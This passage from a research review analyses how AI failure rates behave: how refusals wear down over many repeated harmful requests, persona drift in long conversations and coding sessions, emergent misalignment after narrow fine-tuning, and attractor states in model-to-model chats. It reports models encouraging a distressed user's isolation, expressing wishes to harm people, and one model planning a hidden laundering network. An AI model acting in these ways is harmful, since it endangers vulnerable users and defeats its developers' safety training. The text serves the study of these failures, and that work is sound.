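| The same, if every request had the average chance | 39% | 32% |
| Still refused after 1,000 attempts | 25% | 0.03% |

In the left-hand column, two-thirds of requests are close to all-or-nothing, and two attempts at the same request usually have the same outcome. In the right-hand column, most requests have an intermediate chance of refusal. The average refusal rates per attempt are similar, but after 1,000 attempts a quarter of the requests in the left-hand column are still refused, compared with almost none in the right-hand column. The model is the same in both columns, so the all-or-nothing pattern must depend on the test conditions as well as the model.

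The beta distribution is also an approximation. Nine of the twelve set-ups passed a test of fit, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the misfits partly to an excess of requests with rates near 0 or 1, which suggests two clusters rather than one continuous spread. They also describe an extension in which some requests can never succeed, so the curve would level off above zero. Such requests are hard to distinguish from those with a very low success rate, because even 10,000 refusals in a row are compatible with a 0.03% chance of success per attempt.

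### The hardest request in a finite set

The power law may be only approximate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests and found no fixed exponent. For the models tested to 10,000 attempts, the exponent measured at each point along the curve rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts. He explains the rise with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. It has fewer extremely low rates than a beta distribution, so the share of requests still refused falls increasingly steeply on a logarithmic plot.

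The choice between the log-normal and beta distributions matters for long forecasts. Biroli fitted both to results for up to 100 versions of each request, with 300 answers per version for the log-normal, and used them to forecast the outcome of 10,000 versions with one answer each. On two Qwen models, the log-normal forecast of the share still refused was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and the beta forecast by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

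Beyond some number of attempts, the measured curve also departed from any smooth law and became exponential. Halder and colleagues had reported such a crossover earlier in 2026. Biroli attributes it to the mix of requests rather than to a change in how the model behaves. The curve for a set of 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials, and the one with the lowest rate lasts longest. Once only that request is likely to remain, the curve for the whole set follows the curve for that request. The curve in the two-group example becomes exponential early, halving every 69 attempts from about ten attempts onwards.

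He checked this by drawing random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request dominated, and larger subsets followed it for longer, as expected if the break comes from the size of the test set. Extending the exponential part to a larger population of requests would predict too few refusals.

Where the break falls depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it came at roughly 100 attempts with a lenient judge and at an estimated 20,000 or so, based on the fitted law, with a stricter one. When people checked a sample of that model's answers, they agreed with only 14% of the lenient judge's harmful labels and 79% of the stricter judge's. Changing the judge changed the rates but not the shape of the curve. Biroli did not test frontier models, so whether the drift holds for them is unknown.

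### Refusals that only seem to persist

A mixture of requests can also make a model look as if it has settled into refusing. When all the requests in the two-group example are pooled, 25.5% succeed on the first attempt. Among requests that the model has refused once, 17% succeed on the next attempt. The figure is 11% after two refusals, 2.6% after five and 1.1% after ten. Every attempt is independent, but the success rate falls because the requests that remain are increasingly those that had a low chance from the start. A tester might wrongly conclude that each refusal makes the model more likely to refuse again. The same arithmetic applies when agents repeat tasks of unequal difficulty.

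Comparing attempts at the same request solves this problem. If each attempt is a separate conversation, there should be no trend within a request, however strong the trend in the pooled data. These experiments are therefore evidence of large, lasting differences between requests, but not, by themselves, of a switch within a run.

Intermediate success rates do not rule out distinct modes. A model that complies with a request 50% of the time might enter one of two modes at the start of its answer and stay in it for the rest of the conversation. Counting successes across separate conversations would give the same 50% if the model could instead comply or refuse at any point. Only conversations that continue after the first answer can show the difference.

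## Persona changes in long conversations and after narrow fine-tuning

Much of the research on how models change over a continued conversation concerns the model's persona, the character it presents to the user.

### The default assistant persona

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it can continue a ghost story as readily as a consultant's report. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant, which becomes its default persona. Examples in the prompt can displace this persona, as described earlier. An ordinary conversation can also displace it without anyone intending to.

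To measure such changes, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open-weight models. They chose 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. A system prompt is text that an operator places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. An automated judge discarded answers that did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its default persona.

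The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary answers minus the average for all the roles it played fully. Projecting an answer's activations onto the axis gives a single number, which is high when the answer resembles the default persona and low when it resembles the average role. A separate analysis found that the main direction of variation among the role vectors was similar to this axis in all three models. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name or a past.

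The axis is a continuous scale by construction. One can subtract any two averages and measure positions along the difference, whether or not the personas form separate groups, so the existence of the axis does not show that the assistant is a regime.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues next had a frontier model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. The models moved only slightly and stayed in the assistant's usual range in coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The pattern held for all three models, whichever of three frontier models played the user.

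Some messages, such as emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience, were especially likely to come before a low position on the axis. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the position high. When the researchers predicted the position of each answer from the meaning of the user message before it, the message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous answer. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

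This is indirect evidence against self-reinforcing drift. The simulated user wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so the message also reflects the model's earlier answers. Fitting the message and the previous position together would separate their influences.

### Harmful answers and activation capping

To find out whether distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. The opening answer's distance from the assistant correlated with the share of harmful answers that followed, at 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model, so a straight-line fit would explain roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. Opening answers near the assistant very rarely led to harmful ones. Farther away, the share of harmful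 answers depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally distant from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The position on the axis is therefore a poor substitute for a failure rate. The experiment also assigned the roles by instruction, so it does not measure how often a model causes harm after drifting on its own.

The researchers then tried to prevent drift by capping the activations. At each chosen layer, with h for the activations, v for the axis and τ for a fixed minimum, they replaced h by

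h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along the axis. The formula raises it to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They set τ at about the value of a typical assistant answer. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. They chose these settings based on results from the same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. More than 40% of the harmful answers remained, which suggests that much of the harm does not depend on this one direction.

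### Whether single conversations jump or slide

The published curves for the four domains are averages over many conversations, which can hide sudden switches just as averages over tasks can. Suppose every conversation drops from the top of a scale to the bottom in a single turn, equally likely to be any from the second to the fifteenth. The average then falls in a straight line, exactly as it would if every conversation slid down by one-fourteenth of the scale per turn. But at the eighth turn, half of the conversations that drop suddenly are at the top and half are at the bottom, while all of those that slide are in the middle. The spread of positions at a single turn would therefore distinguish the two cases.

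Lu and colleagues show a few conversations individually. In one, a user in emotional distress grows attached to Llama, whose position on the axis falls slowly until the model endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. Qwen's position also falls gradually in a conversation where it encourages a user's isolation. The users' messages escalate gradually too, so we would expect a gradual fall from a model that responds to each message. Even during a gradual fall, the risk of a harmful answer can jump if it rises steeply over a short stretch of the axis.

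In a third conversation, the first message tells Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and Qwen's position immediately jumps far from the assistant's. It moves further away when the user asks about the broker's background and back when the user asks for explanations, returning to the assistant's range after several of them. Qwen then refuses the next harmful question in half of the sampled answers, after consistently complying before. One case is weak evidence, but a 50% refusal rate looks more like an intermediate stage than a full return to the old behaviour.

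### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work through thousands of steps in one session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real sessions from 29 donors and tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one of them, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied the session's text at 12 points, gave each copy to a model, and asked an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They discarded the copy after each question so that it couldn't affect later ones. For comparison, each model also answered the questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure.

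An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means fully assistant-like. The drift gap, which is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B, which was slightly more assistant-like after the real session than after filler, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Nemotron model. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the gap well.

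The failure here is much milder than in the therapy conversations. A model may say it has no preferences after filler, but say it prefers Python after a coding session. Answers to plain factual questions hardly changed, but the real session made the four Anthropic models in the main panel 17 to 53 percentage points less likely to follow a simple instruction to output one command and nothing else. The size of the drop did not simply follow the drift score. Opus 4.1 had no measurable drift gap and still complied about 17 points less often, so a single change of persona cannot easily explain both results.

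To find when the drift begins, Ding and colleagues sampled the start of the session more densely, with 25 answers per model at each point in each condition. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
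| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Any change mostly happens within the first 25 steps, and the gap then stays roughly level for well over a thousand steps. Assuming a constant rate of drift per step would therefore badly overestimate the gap late in a session. Sonnet 4.6's rise between steps 5 and 25 could be a switch or a steep curve, since there are no measurements in between and each value is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. An earlier pilot with five answers per point put Haiku's gap at step 1 at 0.60, which looked like an immediate onset. With 25 answers, the gap was 0.24, which is not distinguishable from zero.

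The larger set of sessions shows the same pattern for Claude Sonnet 5. Its gap was already present a tenth of the way into a session and then declined slightly, and none of the 57 trajectories showed a detectable trend or jump. However, most tests gave the model a fixed window of roughly 30,000 characters, which limits how much drift can accumulate. With the complete text, the gap changed by 0.01 from start to end, but the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.18.

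Coding agents regularly go through compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a session with a summary to save space. On average, this did not appear to restore the default persona. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which the researchers had agreed in advance to treat as no change.

The absolute size of the drift is much less certain than its shape. For Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17, but five judges from different model families gave values from −0.12 to 0.17. The ranking of models was more stable, and the newest models differed widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6 in tests from September 2026.

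### Correcting drift with a reminder

Ding and colleagues also inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens between the session and the question. It reminded the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave one example of a terse answer. On nearly all models, this brought the score close to 3. In a follow-up on Sonnet 5, the average was 1.54 without the reminder and 2.91 with it. Exchanges in the same format about other topics, such as unit conversions, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Some of the benefit therefore comes from any orderly interruption, but most comes from the reminder's content.

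"Recovery" is a slightly misleading word for this change, because the reminder did not return Sonnet 4.5 to its starting point. The model averaged 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real session and 3.00 after the reminder. The reminder contained instructions for answering questions about preferences, and the model followed them, as it probably would have done before any drift. The effect lasted for at least 20 further exchanges, which shows that the model kept following an instruction that was still in its context.

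The drift also seems to be a response to text. The 23 models were reading a session written by a Claude agent, so their drift cannot come from a state they built up through their own earlier steps. In follow-up tests, a shuffled or unrelated session moved the score about as much as the true history did. The long coding sessions are therefore best described as a condition that changes the rate of certain answers, and the effect is mostly complete after a few dozen steps.

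The two kinds of drift may not share a mechanism. Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis after a coding session. The model's position on the axis recovered as they increased the steering strength, but the judge's scores did not.

### An agent that lost its system prompt

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) is a case study of an abrupt persona change, which it traces to the software around the model. Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, received automatic "heartbeat" messages at intervals, asking it to check for anything that needed doing. After a series of these, it answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and claiming that it could not message the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive messages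 had gradually displaced the persona, but he could not reproduce the failure in 46 attempts that kept the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

The cause was a software fault. The program that ran the agent supplied the persona when it started a session but not when it resumed one. From the second turn on, the model received an intact conversation history, but its system prompt lacked the persona and was about 27,000 characters long instead of 45,000.

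Fraile Navarro then varied the system prompt and the number of heartbeats. The agent counted as failing if it disowned the persona, did not recognise the chat channel, or answered with the code meant for heartbeats.

| Persona in the system prompt | Heartbeats before the user's message | Sessions with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 |
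| First turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 |

The number of heartbeats made no clear difference to the failure rate, so there is no sign of slow accumulation. The missing prompt was not sufficient by itself, however. When a conversation rich in references to the persona came before the first turn without it, the agent did not disown Paul in any of 20 sessions. A single heartbeat in place of that conversation was enough to bring on the failure. (The test covers one model and one program, and 20 clean sessions are compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.)

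Pooling all 60 sessions in the table gives a failure rate of 62%, which describes neither condition. The useful variable is whether the system prompt contains the persona, which an operator can check in the software's log. Switches like this are easy to include in a failure-rate model once someone knows to look for them, but hard to anticipate from tests that always supply the full prompt.

### What easy recovery implies for persistence

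In all these cases, a small change in the text can bring back the default or assigned persona. Several practical questions were enough for Qwen's broker, and a reminder was enough for the coding models. Restoring Paul's system prompt worked in 10 of 10 sessions, and in 5 of 5 when the prompt was removed and restored within the same conversation. Recovery would probably be harder if a lasting internal state maintained the changed persona. The results fit better with a model that recomputes its persona on every turn from the text in its context.

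A drifted persona can still last a long time because its cause can persist. A user who is becoming more isolated will probably keep writing distressed messages, and a software fault remains until someone fixes it. If each turn has a one-in-twenty chance of containing a message that restores the model's usual persona, drift lasts twenty turns on average, even if the model recovers immediately after that message. The time until something corrects the model therefore matters as much to a risk estimate as how easily it can be corrected.

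There is little evidence on how long such episodes last. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) gives some for a voice assistant for older adults, where drift means departing from the assistant's intended functions, boundaries or procedures. Of 4,338 assistant turns, 455 drifted, in 214 unbroken runs that averaged 2.1 turns. Independent failures at the overall rate of 10.5% would give runs averaging 1.1 turns. The longer runs suggest some persistence but don't establish it, because the drift rate also varied widely between kinds of session and over time. In physical wellness sessions it rose from 3% at the start to a peak of 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Even at a constant 38%, independent failures would give runs averaging only 1.6 turns, but sessions with still higher rates could explain the rest of the difference.

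Recovery can also be incomplete in ways that a casual observer would miss. In Fraile Navarro's experiment, the user's correction that had worked in the original incident restored ordinary conversation in 13 of 37 affected sessions. He then asked recovered agents who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the system prompt. The others usually identified themselves as Claude, the model's default identity, while otherwise chatting normally. A tester who counted only visible oddities would have recorded a short episode that had not in fact ended. (He settled on this way of scoring after two earlier schemes proved ambiguous, though the gap was almost as large under the original one.)

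The test described at the start, in which the record of a drifted conversation is edited and the conversation continues, would show more directly whether the drift itself affects later turns. This question is harder to answer for conversations between two models, because each model's drift becomes the other's input.

### Narrow fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also change a persona by updating the model's weights. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it sometimes expressed a wish to harm people when asked about unrelated matters. They called this emergent misalignment. It could appear suddenly or gradually over successive weight updates, but either way the change happens during training, not within a conversation.

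The main evidence for a sudden change comes from Turner and colleagues (2025). They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so it can write in only one direction. According to Truong's (2026) summary in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the model learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and the change was visible in both its weights and its behaviour. Turner and colleagues measured how sharply the vector's path turned during training. At each step, they calculated the cosine similarity between two displacements, one from the vector's current position to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a peak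 marks a sharp turn.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke down the change in a model's outputs during fine-tuning into several qualities described in plain language. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training pushes on the weights, peaked well before the behaviour changed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarises the results as showing that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. This order fits a series of overlapping changes better than a single switch, which would change everything at about the same time.

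### The dispute over the transition

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) tried to reproduce the turning point by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 personal finance questions, each with a good and a bad answer. They alternated between good and bad answers over three phases, using both rank 1 and rank 32. The bad advice made the model broadly misaligned. In the first phase, the path of the rank-1 vector turned sharply at about step 200, but misaligned answers did not increase at that point. In later phases the path turned repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. They conclude that such turns are not a reliable sign of misalignment.

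The researchers at first saw what seemed to be an even more striking switch in the opposite direction. About 40 examples of good advice removed the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. This apparent resistance came largely from the data, in which the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

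This is a useful correction but not a refutation. The study covers one model and mainly one dataset. The researchers compare the turn at step 200, which comes from a rank-1 run, with scores labelled as coming from the rank-32 runs. Even if a turn in the weights doesn't predict behaviour, the behaviour itself may still change abruptly.

Using a score cutoff to count misaligned answers can make a gradual change look like an abrupt transition. Rao and colleagues, following earlier work, count an answer as misaligned if a judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If alignment scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and training lowered the average from 75 to 60, 45, 30 and 15, the share of answers below 30 would rise from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%.

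Schreiber and Goldstein avoid this problem by averaging scores on a scale of 0 to 10, and they still find a sharp change in one model. They compared checkpoints of 12 open models trained on insecure code with checkpoints of the same models trained on secure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew quickly. By then the model had learned 93% of the coding task. However, only two of the 12 models became misaligned under both random seeds, and for one of them, Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Each run also had only about 40 steps, so each step was a large update. With checkpoints a few steps apart, a steep curve would look much the same as a discontinuity.

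*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the steep-curve reading with small models on a different task. It attributes both sharp jumps and slow drifts during fine-tuning to one smooth process, in which the scores for candidate tokens cross the range where their conversion into probabilities saturates. This is the same effect described at the start for temperature, but with the training step as the input. This explanation has not been tested on DeepSeek's curve.

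Results from rank 1 may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was most misaligned at rank 1, and its misalignment rate fell almost to zero as the rank rose to 64. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports instead that misalignment rose steadily from rank 4 to rank 128. Full fine-tuning on that paper's dangerous datasets gave rates between 17% and 37%. The models and data differ, so these results need not conflict, but neither trend is a general rule.

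### After training, the misalignment varies by question

Even when misalignment develops abruptly, the resulting model misbehaves only some of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues measured a rate of about 20% on eight questions selected because the answers were interesting, and about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied across questions, and that the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. A fine-tuned model is thus closer to a mixture, in which some questions are much riskier than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tested eight behaviours, reports that models with the same overall rate can also differ in the kind of harm.

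Changes from fine-tuning are more persistent than drift within a conversation, because starting a new conversation clears the old context but leaves the weights unchanged. Every user of a misaligned model faces the same raised failure rate, and failures across a thousand separate conversations share one cause. Treating those conversations as independent may give the right average failure rate and still badly understate the chance that many of them fail together.

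## Conversations between models: claims of attractors and tipping points

When two language models talk to each other, each one's output becomes the other's input, and no person brings the conversation back to its subject. Researchers who leave such conversations running often find that the conversations end in similar ways. Some call these endings attractors, meaning patterns that a process returns to from different starting points.

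An attractor would be a good candidate for a regime, because a conversation that reached it would stay there and might have its own failure rate. To show that an attractor exists, a tester needs conversations that reach a similar state from different starting points. It would be stronger evidence if the tester also disturbed some conversations after they settled and found that they returned to that state.

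### How feedback can create lasting states

A smooth response can produce lasting states once its output feeds back into its input. Suppose that the chance of the next message being in some style, say mystical poetry, depends on the share x of recent messages already in that style:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − ½))).

This is the logistic curve again. As the conversation goes on, the share x moves towards p. If b is 3, x tends to one half wherever it starts. If b is 6, it settles near 93% when it starts above one half and near 7% when it starts below. The behaviour changes at b = 4, where the curve is just steep enough for each poetic message to lead to one more. So the smooth curves for examples in a prompt don't rule out distinct regimes in a long conversation.

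### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on how the company tested the models. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the models soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space standing for silence. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90% to the whole progression, but the system card gives that figure only for the first stage.

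The card also reports word and emoji counts for 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average. Emoji use varied much more, and the most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of conversations. A spiral emoji appeared in 16.5% and averaged 15 uses per conversation across all 200, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total. So the conversations shared an opening stage but ended rather differently.

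The outcome depended heavily on the models having no way to end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it, they did so after about seven turns, typically after discussing philosophy and expressing gratitude but before producing any spiritual content.

The best evidence for an attractor comes from conversations that began on unrelated subjects. When Opus 4 was given a specific task or role in automated audits, it still entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, where the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking, the model began by planning a hidden network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended by writing short lines about a gateless gate.

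That 13% is hard to extrapolate. If the chance of entering the state were the same on every turn, it would be 0.28% per turn, and 43% of conversations would enter the state within 200 turns. If instead an eighth of the scenarios almost always led to the state and the rest never did, longer conversations would not raise the rate. Running each scenario several times would distinguish these two cases.

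Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the pattern in seven other models by having each talk to a copy of itself for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The researchers followed up 30 of the conversations with questionnaires, none of them Haiku's. Of these, 21 reached the state, but few individual models had a rate close to the pooled 70%.

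Two features of the design limit what it can show about attractors. All these conversations opened with "Hello!" and the same invitation to explore freely, so any differences in how the same model's conversations began came only from chance. A judge model also placed each stretch of 14 messages in one of six ordered phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. If a model had settled into some other lasting habit, the judge would have placed it in an earlier phase.

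The state also did not make the models less safe. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed the finished conversations before harmful requests, and every model with room to improve gave more safe answers than it did without a prior conversation. The gain was larger after conversations that had reached the state, but these came mostly from different models than the conversations that had not. Conversations about arithmetic also made DeepSeek harder to misuse, so length or a steady tone may explain much of the effect. Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests after a conversation, whether or not that conversation had reached the state.

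Conversations between models can also end in repetition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025) reports on pairs of models that talked for 25 turns. Most pairs stayed coherent for several turns, then began to repeat each other's last message and usually continued until the end, though some never began repeating. This is clear persistence, and feedback explains it well, since each repetition gives both models more of the same text to continue.

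### Debates and the basin score

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more controlled setting. Two models debated 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one told to support a position and the other to oppose it. The debaters were the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. Seven models took part in both settings, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for 10 turns.

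The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and subtracted the topic's average embedding. The embedding of the last message is the conversation's endpoint. On average, self-play conversations began in a shared region, and each model's conversations gradually moved towards a separate region.

To measure how separate these endpoints were, Ko and Geiping defined a basin score for each model A:

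S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A).

W(A) is A's spread, the mean squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. d²(A, B) is the mean squared distance between A's endpoints and B's, over all pairs, where B is the other model for which this distance is smallest. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as a sign that the model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's.

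In fact the score cannot fall below 1. Each endpoint is its model's centre, μ, plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero. When one averages the squared distances over all pairs, the cross terms vanish and leave

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + |μ_A − μ_B|².

Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + |μ_A − μ_B|²/W(A).

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so a score above 1 is not evidence that two clusters are separate. For example, two identical clusters score exactly 2, and a wide cluster with a narrow one at its centre scores between 1 and 2. Four of the eight models score below 2.

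Only the last term measures the gap between centres. The spreads and scores in Ko and Geiping's appendix are enough to calculate it.

| Model | Basin score | Own spread | Squared gap between centres, relative to own spread | Spread across topics, last turn relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.072 | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.138 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.300 | 1.07 | 1.49 |
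| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.143 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.574 | 0.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.384 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.312 | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.375 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Gemini Flash scores high mostly because its endpoints have a small spread, half that of its nearest neighbour, GPT-4o mini. For most models, the gap between centres is smaller than the typical distance from an endpoint to its own centre. The gaps are still larger than chance would produce. With 20 endpoints per model, two samples from the same cloud would have a squared gap of about a tenth of the cloud's spread, and the smallest value in the table is 0.31. In 384 dimensions, even a modest gap can be enough for a classifier to tell two models apart, because the spread is divided among many directions.

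Ko and Geiping's other statistics suggest that the models' endpoints overlap heavily. The variance between the models' centres exceeds a model's own spread for only three of the eight models. Ko and Geiping also computed a silhouette score, which compares each endpoint's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping the endpoints by model in a two-dimensional projection gave 0.066, which is higher than the scores for shuffled labels and for grouping by topic (−0.032), but close to zero.

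The last column is the most direct test of an attractor. If a model's debates were converging on one pattern, debates on different topics should end closer together than they began. They did for three models but ended further apart for the other five. The comparison is imperfect because six models have the same spread at the first turn, presumably because the researchers wrote a fixed opening statement for it. Ko and Geiping describe broad regions, with no collapse to a single point.

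They also checked whether the regions depended on the set-up. Giving both debaters a neutral role produced the same general picture, as did using a different embedding model. In the self-play settings repeated with three seeds, the runs ended in comparable regions. It is reasonable to conclude that each model has a recognisable manner late in a debate.

A model can have a recognisable manner without having several distinct regimes. Even perfect separation between models would only mean that Claude Haiku's conversations end up somewhere different from Grok's, which an analyst can handle by estimating a failure rate for each model. A single model has several regimes if its conversations, under the same conditions, end in two or more separate places, or jump from one to another and stay there. The statistics above cannot detect this because they reduce each model to one centre and one spread.

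The mixed debates are more useful for risk estimates. Across 17 pairs, the two debaters' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play, ranging from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1.3% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least towards its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. A failure rate measured in self-play may therefore not hold with another partner. The influence also looks graded, since at least 98% of endpoints lay between the two models' self-play endpoints. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the endpoints vary so much that even a new self-play run would tend to land in between.

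### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo (2025) make the boldest claim of a switch. Their paper, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, gives a formula for how many good statements a model will produce before it switches to bad ones.

The analysis starts from a single attention head, the component that lets a model draw on earlier text. Each symbol in the conversation, which can be a word or a whole phrase, is a vector. The head takes the dot product of the latest symbol with every symbol so far, including itself. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The head then averages the vectors, weighting each by e raised to its dot product. The next symbol is the candidate whose dot product with this average is largest.

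Let A be the prompt, B good content and D bad content. After n good outputs, the latest symbol is B, so the prompt has weight e^(A·B) and each good output has weight e^(B·B). Bad content overtakes good content when

n · (B·D − B·B) · e^(B·B) > (A·B − A·D) · e^(A·B).

Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)],

rounded up. With a longer prompt, the numerator becomes a sum over its symbols.

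In Johnson and Huo's worked example, A is the prompt, B is good content and D is bad content. The dot products are 0.314 for A·B, 0.171 for A·D, 0.672 for B·B and 0.710 for B·D. After weighting, the prompt shifts the head toward good content by 0.196, and each good output shifts it toward bad content by 0.074. Cancelling the prompt's effect takes 2.65 good outputs, so the head produces three good outputs and then a bad one.

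Good outputs push towards bad ones only if B·D is greater than B·B, which requires the bad vector to be longer than the good one. D·D is then also greater than B·D, so bad content reinforces itself and the output does not switch back. If B·D is smaller than B·B, good content is stable and never tips. If the prompt already favours bad content, the output is bad from the start. In this idealised head, the probability of tipping is zero until n* and one after that. Sampling at a higher temperature makes the transition more gradual.

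The formula is exact for this simplified head but only approximate for a real model, which has many heads and layers. To apply it, Johnson and Huo treat the whole model as one effective head and take the vectors from its second-to-last layer. For each subject, they define in advance six "good" phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and six "bad" ones, such as "The Earth is flat", and average each set into one vector. The formula therefore covers only failures that someone has thought to write down. It also handles negation poorly, because the vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to those for the bad phrases.

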